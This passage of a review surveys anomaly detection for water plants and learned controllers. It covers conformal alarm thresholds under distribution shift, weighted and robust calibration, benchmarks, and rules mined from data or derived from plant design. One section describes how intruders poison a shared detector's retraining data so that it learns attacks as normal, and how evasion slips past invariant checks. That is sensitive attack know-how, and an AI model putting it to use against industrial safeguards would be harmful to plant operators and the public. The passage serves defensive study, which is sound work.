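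Their results suggest that this is only roughly true. In one setting, the evidence from the last 20 images had to exceed about 9 million to raise an alarm. If the p-values had been independent, the chance of that happening anywhere in the 108 normal episodes would have been less than 1 in 500, but it happened in one of them. (Another possible cause is their formula for the p-value, which leaves the new score out of the count. A record score then has a p-value of 0 and gives infinite evidence, unless the software sets a minimum.)

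Giving each run a single score avoids the dependence between time steps. This suits a robot that starts each task afresh, but a waterworks has only one long run. Its operator can treat each day as a run, but consecutive days have similar weather and demand, so these runs are not fully independent. Cao and colleagues' monitor does not need successive steps to be independent, because it tests a condition on the average next value of the barrier given the current state.

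The guarantee also weakens when the surroundings change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) is about deciding when an optimisation program can stop, but its bound applies to calibrated thresholds more generally. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event (the total variation distance). The false alarm rate can then rise from $\alpha$ to at most $\alpha + \rho$.

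This is reassuring for a rate of 10% but not for a very low one. If $\alpha$ is 0.0003 per reading and $\rho$ is just 0.01, the rate could rise to 0.0103, 34 times as high. The plant would then go from 26 seconds of false alarms a day to almost 15 minutes.

A policy update changes the conditions even if the weather and the plant stay the same. Suppose the policy kept the tank below 80 cm on the calibration days. A new policy fills it to 95 cm, where the water splashes the level sensor and residuals of 0.8 cm are common. The old threshold of 0.68 cm now causes a false alarm most days.

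*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) analyses this problem for controllers that use a learned dynamics model. It uses conformal calibration to bound the model's error, so that the controller can leave a large enough safety margin. But changing the margin changes which states the controller visits, and the model's error depends on those states. A margin calibrated under one controller may therefore be too small for the new controller that uses it.

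In one example, the model predicts the effect of a command in the wrong direction. The policy that supplied the calibration data always pushed the system away from the danger boundary, so it was perfectly safe, and the calibrated error limit was correct for it. A new controller that relies on the same model and error limit would push the system across the boundary when it got there.

### What newer variants restore

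Newer forms of conformal calibration replace exchangeability with weaker assumptions, but each requires the operator to know something about the change.

Weighted calibration gives more weight to calibration scores from situations that will become more common. Suppose the tank was nearly full on the three days with the highest residuals (0.61, 0.68 and 0.90 cm). The new policy will keep it nearly full on two days in three instead of one in three, so each of those scores should count four times as much as each of the others. If a new day with a nearly full tank has a score of 0.70 cm, its unweighted p-value is 0.20, low enough for an alarm at the 20% level, but its weighted p-value is 0.36, which is too high for one.

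This works only if the calibration data include some days with a full tank. The operator also has to estimate how much more common those days will be, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that errors in this estimate can weaken the guarantee.

Robust calibration allows for the worst change within a stated limit. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts a range of future states and triggers a safety override if any of them would break a rule. To account for a change in conditions, the monitor widens this range according to an assumed limit on the f-divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. The guarantee no longer holds if the real change exceeds that limit.

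Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate such a limit for a policy update instead of assuming it. They analyse how strongly the system's path depends on the controller's settings, and use this to limit how much the model's error can grow from one update to the next, which they call a distribution shift budget. For the tank, the operator might allow an increase of 0.15 cm, use a threshold of 0.83 cm for the first days under the new policy, and then recalibrate with data from those days. If a policy change would exceed the budget, the operator would have to introduce it in smaller steps. The researchers prove that the guarantee carries over from one update to the next and demonstrate the method in three case studies. However, they use it to keep controllers safe rather than to set alarm thresholds, so its effect on false alarms still needs testing.

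Adaptive calibration adjusts the threshold as results come in. It can follow any kind of change, but according to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, it generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control. Raising an alarm threshold after every false alarm would also require someone to decide which alarms were false. If the threshold rose after every alarm, an attacker could raise it by triggering many alarms.

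Prinster and colleagues' system, WATCH, combines weighting with the accumulation of evidence. It adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises an alarm when the relation between inputs and outputs changes, or when the inputs become too unfamiliar to adapt to. In their example, the model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. WATCH should raise an alarm if a new microbe appears that is unusually dangerous to children, but not if the patients include a few more young adults, because the model's training data already covers such patients well.

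The same distinction could help after a policy update. If the inputs are the tank's level and the commands, and the output is the next level, a new policy changes only how often each input occurs, while a leak changes the output for a given input. In principle, WATCH could adapt to the new policy and still detect the leak. But Prinster and colleagues developed it for AI models in general, not for controllers, whose readings depend on one another over time.

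Some designers accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns how likely a system is to move from each state to the next. It stores each probability as a range and estimates the danger from the worst values in these ranges. If the recorded runs show only that the risk of a collision is between 10% and 30%, the monitor uses 30%. With an alarm threshold of 25%, it raises an alarm even though the true risk may be 10%. More data narrow the ranges, which reduces these unnecessary alarms.

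### Learning an attack as normal

Recalibrating or retraining a detector after every policy update creates a security problem. If an intruder is already in the plant's network, the new "normal" data may include the intruder's false readings, which the detector then learns to accept. Nijsse and colleagues cite the security company Dragos, which reports that ransomware groups that attacked industrial organisations in 2025 stayed in operational networks for 42 days on average. An intruder who stays that long would be present for at least one update of a policy retrained monthly.

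Nijsse and colleagues studied such poisoning among plants that train a shared detector. They split SWaT's normal recording into ten parts to represent ten plants, three of them malicious. The malicious plants replaced a quarter of their data with recordings of particular attacks and sampled these often enough to fill half of each training batch. The detector, an autoencoder, learned to reconstruct the attacks as if they were normal.

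With ordinary averaging of the plants' contributions, poisoning reduced the share of the targeted attacks' data points that the detector flagged by 11.7 percentage points. In a related set of runs, poisoning also reduced detection of the targeted attacks, but the detector's F1 score over the whole recording did not fall, so an operator who checked only that score after retraining would have missed the problem.

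Their defence rejects training data in which more than 1% of rows break the invariants. They tested it against an attacker who knows every invariant and its tolerance and changes the poisoned data just enough to comply. These changes alone removed 55% of the damage, averaged over five ways of combining the plants' contributions, because they distorted the attack that the detector was supposed to learn. Rejecting the data that still failed the check raised this to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

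The result depends heavily on the number of invariants. The 78% figure is for nine; with five, the check gave no significant benefit beyond the distortion. Even with nine, 38 of 60 altered batches passed the check. It removed 19% to 40% of the damage when it excluded none of the three malicious plants, 75% to 86% when it excluded one, and all of it when it excluded all three.

Some of the altered batches might have failed simpler checks. One contained a flow meter reading of −62 m³/h, which a limit on the meter's range would presumably have caught. False data made from genuine recordings are harder to reject. When Nijsse and colleagues cut such recordings into pieces and rearranged them, at most 0.36% of rows broke a rule, because every piece obeyed the laws of physics. On HAI, the testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, they found only three weak mass balances and no pump or valve rules,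 so every batch passed.

The check rejected no honest data, but the margin was small. In the honest part of SWaT's recording with the highest share of violations, 0.51% of rows broke a rule, so the check would have rejected that part if the limit had been 0.5%.

A single plant that retrains its own detector has the same weakness, but Nijsse and colleagues didn't test that case. The damage might be greater because no data from uncompromised plants would dilute the poisoned data. But the plant's operator can inspect all the data, while confidentiality prevents the coordinator of a shared detector from doing so.

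Plant relations such as mass balances don't change with the policy, so an operator could use the existing ones to screen data collected after an update. Mass balances wouldn't detect a tampered controller, but the operator could exclude its data by recomputing the commands with a trusted copy of the new policy.

### What the tests include

The tests in this field fall into two largely separate groups. Tests on water plants include deliberate attacks but use controllers that follow fixed rules, while tests on robots usually include learned policies but involve mostly accidental problems. BATADAL, one of Nijsse and colleagues' water datasets, contains 14 attacks and a year of hourly data from a simulated city network with seven tanks and 11 pumps.

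| Test | Controller | Plant | What goes wrong | Does the attacker know the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT recording | Fixed rules | Physical | 36 attacks | No |
| BATADAL | Fixed rules | Simulated | 14 attacks | No |
| SAVIOR | Conventional autopilot | Physical and simulated | False sensor readings | In some tests |
| Danesh and Fern | Learned | Simulated | Eight types of fault | No attacker |
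| Xu and colleagues | Learned | Physical and simulated | Disturbances, such as a pulled towel | No attacker |
| Cai and Koutsoukos | Learned | Simulated | Rain and painted lines | No |
| Parameshwaran and colleagues | Learned | Simulated | Replayed camera images | No |

Danesh and Fern's benchmark tests detectors on accidental faults. They recorded 10,000 normal runs for each task and 1,000 runs for each type of fault. The faulty readings went to the policy as well as the detector, so the policy reacted to them as it would in reality. Danesh and Fern kept the faults mild enough that the policy didn't fail immediately, since a crash is trivial to detect. For example, sensor failures reduced the lunar lander's average reward from 213.5 to 124.4. The test is therefore a fair measure of early warning, but random faults don't target the detector's weak points as an intruder might.

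In Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment, an attacker painted black lines on a simulated road to steer a self-driving car off course. The car's controller was a network that had learned from human drivers. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, including 36 in which the car didn't crash. Cai and Koutsoukos report no false alarm rate for this experiment, and they leave open how well the monitor would detect lines designed to deceive both it and the controller.

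The missing combination matters because results from one group may not carry over to the other. A learned policy would invalidate many of the rules that catch attacks on SWaT, and a monitor tested on a robot's accidental failures may miss realistic false readings. Dash, Karimibuiki and Pattabiraman designed attacks to evade the detector, but their vehicles had conventional controllers.

SpecGuard comes closer to the full combination, because its learned recovery policy controlled real vehicles during attacks on their sensors. But its main results measure how often the vehicles recovered, so they don't show how reliably a detector would catch attacks designed to evade it.

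### Combining rules from design and data

Informed attackers can also exploit gaps in the data a detector learned its rules from. In Maiti, Yoong and colleagues' *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the attacker has read the plant's recorded data but has no access to the detector. The paper proposes combining rules mined from data with rules derived from the plant's design.

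The mined rules use the same kinds of predicates as Feng and colleagues' method. On an ordinary SWaT log, the rules had a false positive rate of 0.1%. Maiti and colleagues then altered records in the log in five ways. One alteration involved a pump and its standby, which can do the same job. It raised the false positive rate to 99.4% because the rules treated a legitimate combination as abnormal. In three of the other cases, Maiti and colleagues' counts imply that the rules flagged only about 20 of 1,908 altered records.

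Maiti and colleagues derive the design rules from what each part of the plant is supposed to do. One requirement is to pump water from the first stage to a tank in the third. They work out all the permitted combinations of tank, valve and pump states from this requirement, with a plant engineer's help. Water may flow if the first tank isn't low, the valve between the tanks is open, the receiving tank isn't full and either of the two pumps is running. The rule allows the standby pump to run even if it never ran while the log was being recorded.

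The two kinds of rules can cover each other's gaps. If a mined rule raises an alarm but the design rules for the same devices don't, the situation may be missing from the log. Mined rules can also include connections the engineers didn't think of. An operator still has to decide whether to respond when either kind of rule raises an alarm, as Sentinel does with its two detectors, or only when both do, as FIPER does.

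It is unclear how well the design rules performed. Maiti and colleagues say in their introduction that nine new rules detect four of the five types of attack. In their evaluation, they report no missed attacks, although the rules raised no alarm for the altered pumps. In their conclusion, they write that the rules can't detect that someone is attempting an attack. They may mean only the pumps, where the altered records describe a permitted state and an alarm would be false. They also tested the rules on random records that they had labelled using the same rules, which makes good results almost inevitable. The attacks were edits to a log, so they had no effect on the water or the controllers.

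Each design rule covers only the devices needed for one requirement, so an attack on unrelated devices in different stages can go undetected. Some rules, such as "the pump starts when the next tank is low", describe only how the old controller worked. Others, such as "no pump runs when its own tank is low", protect the equipment, so engineers could impose them on a learned policy and keep checking them.
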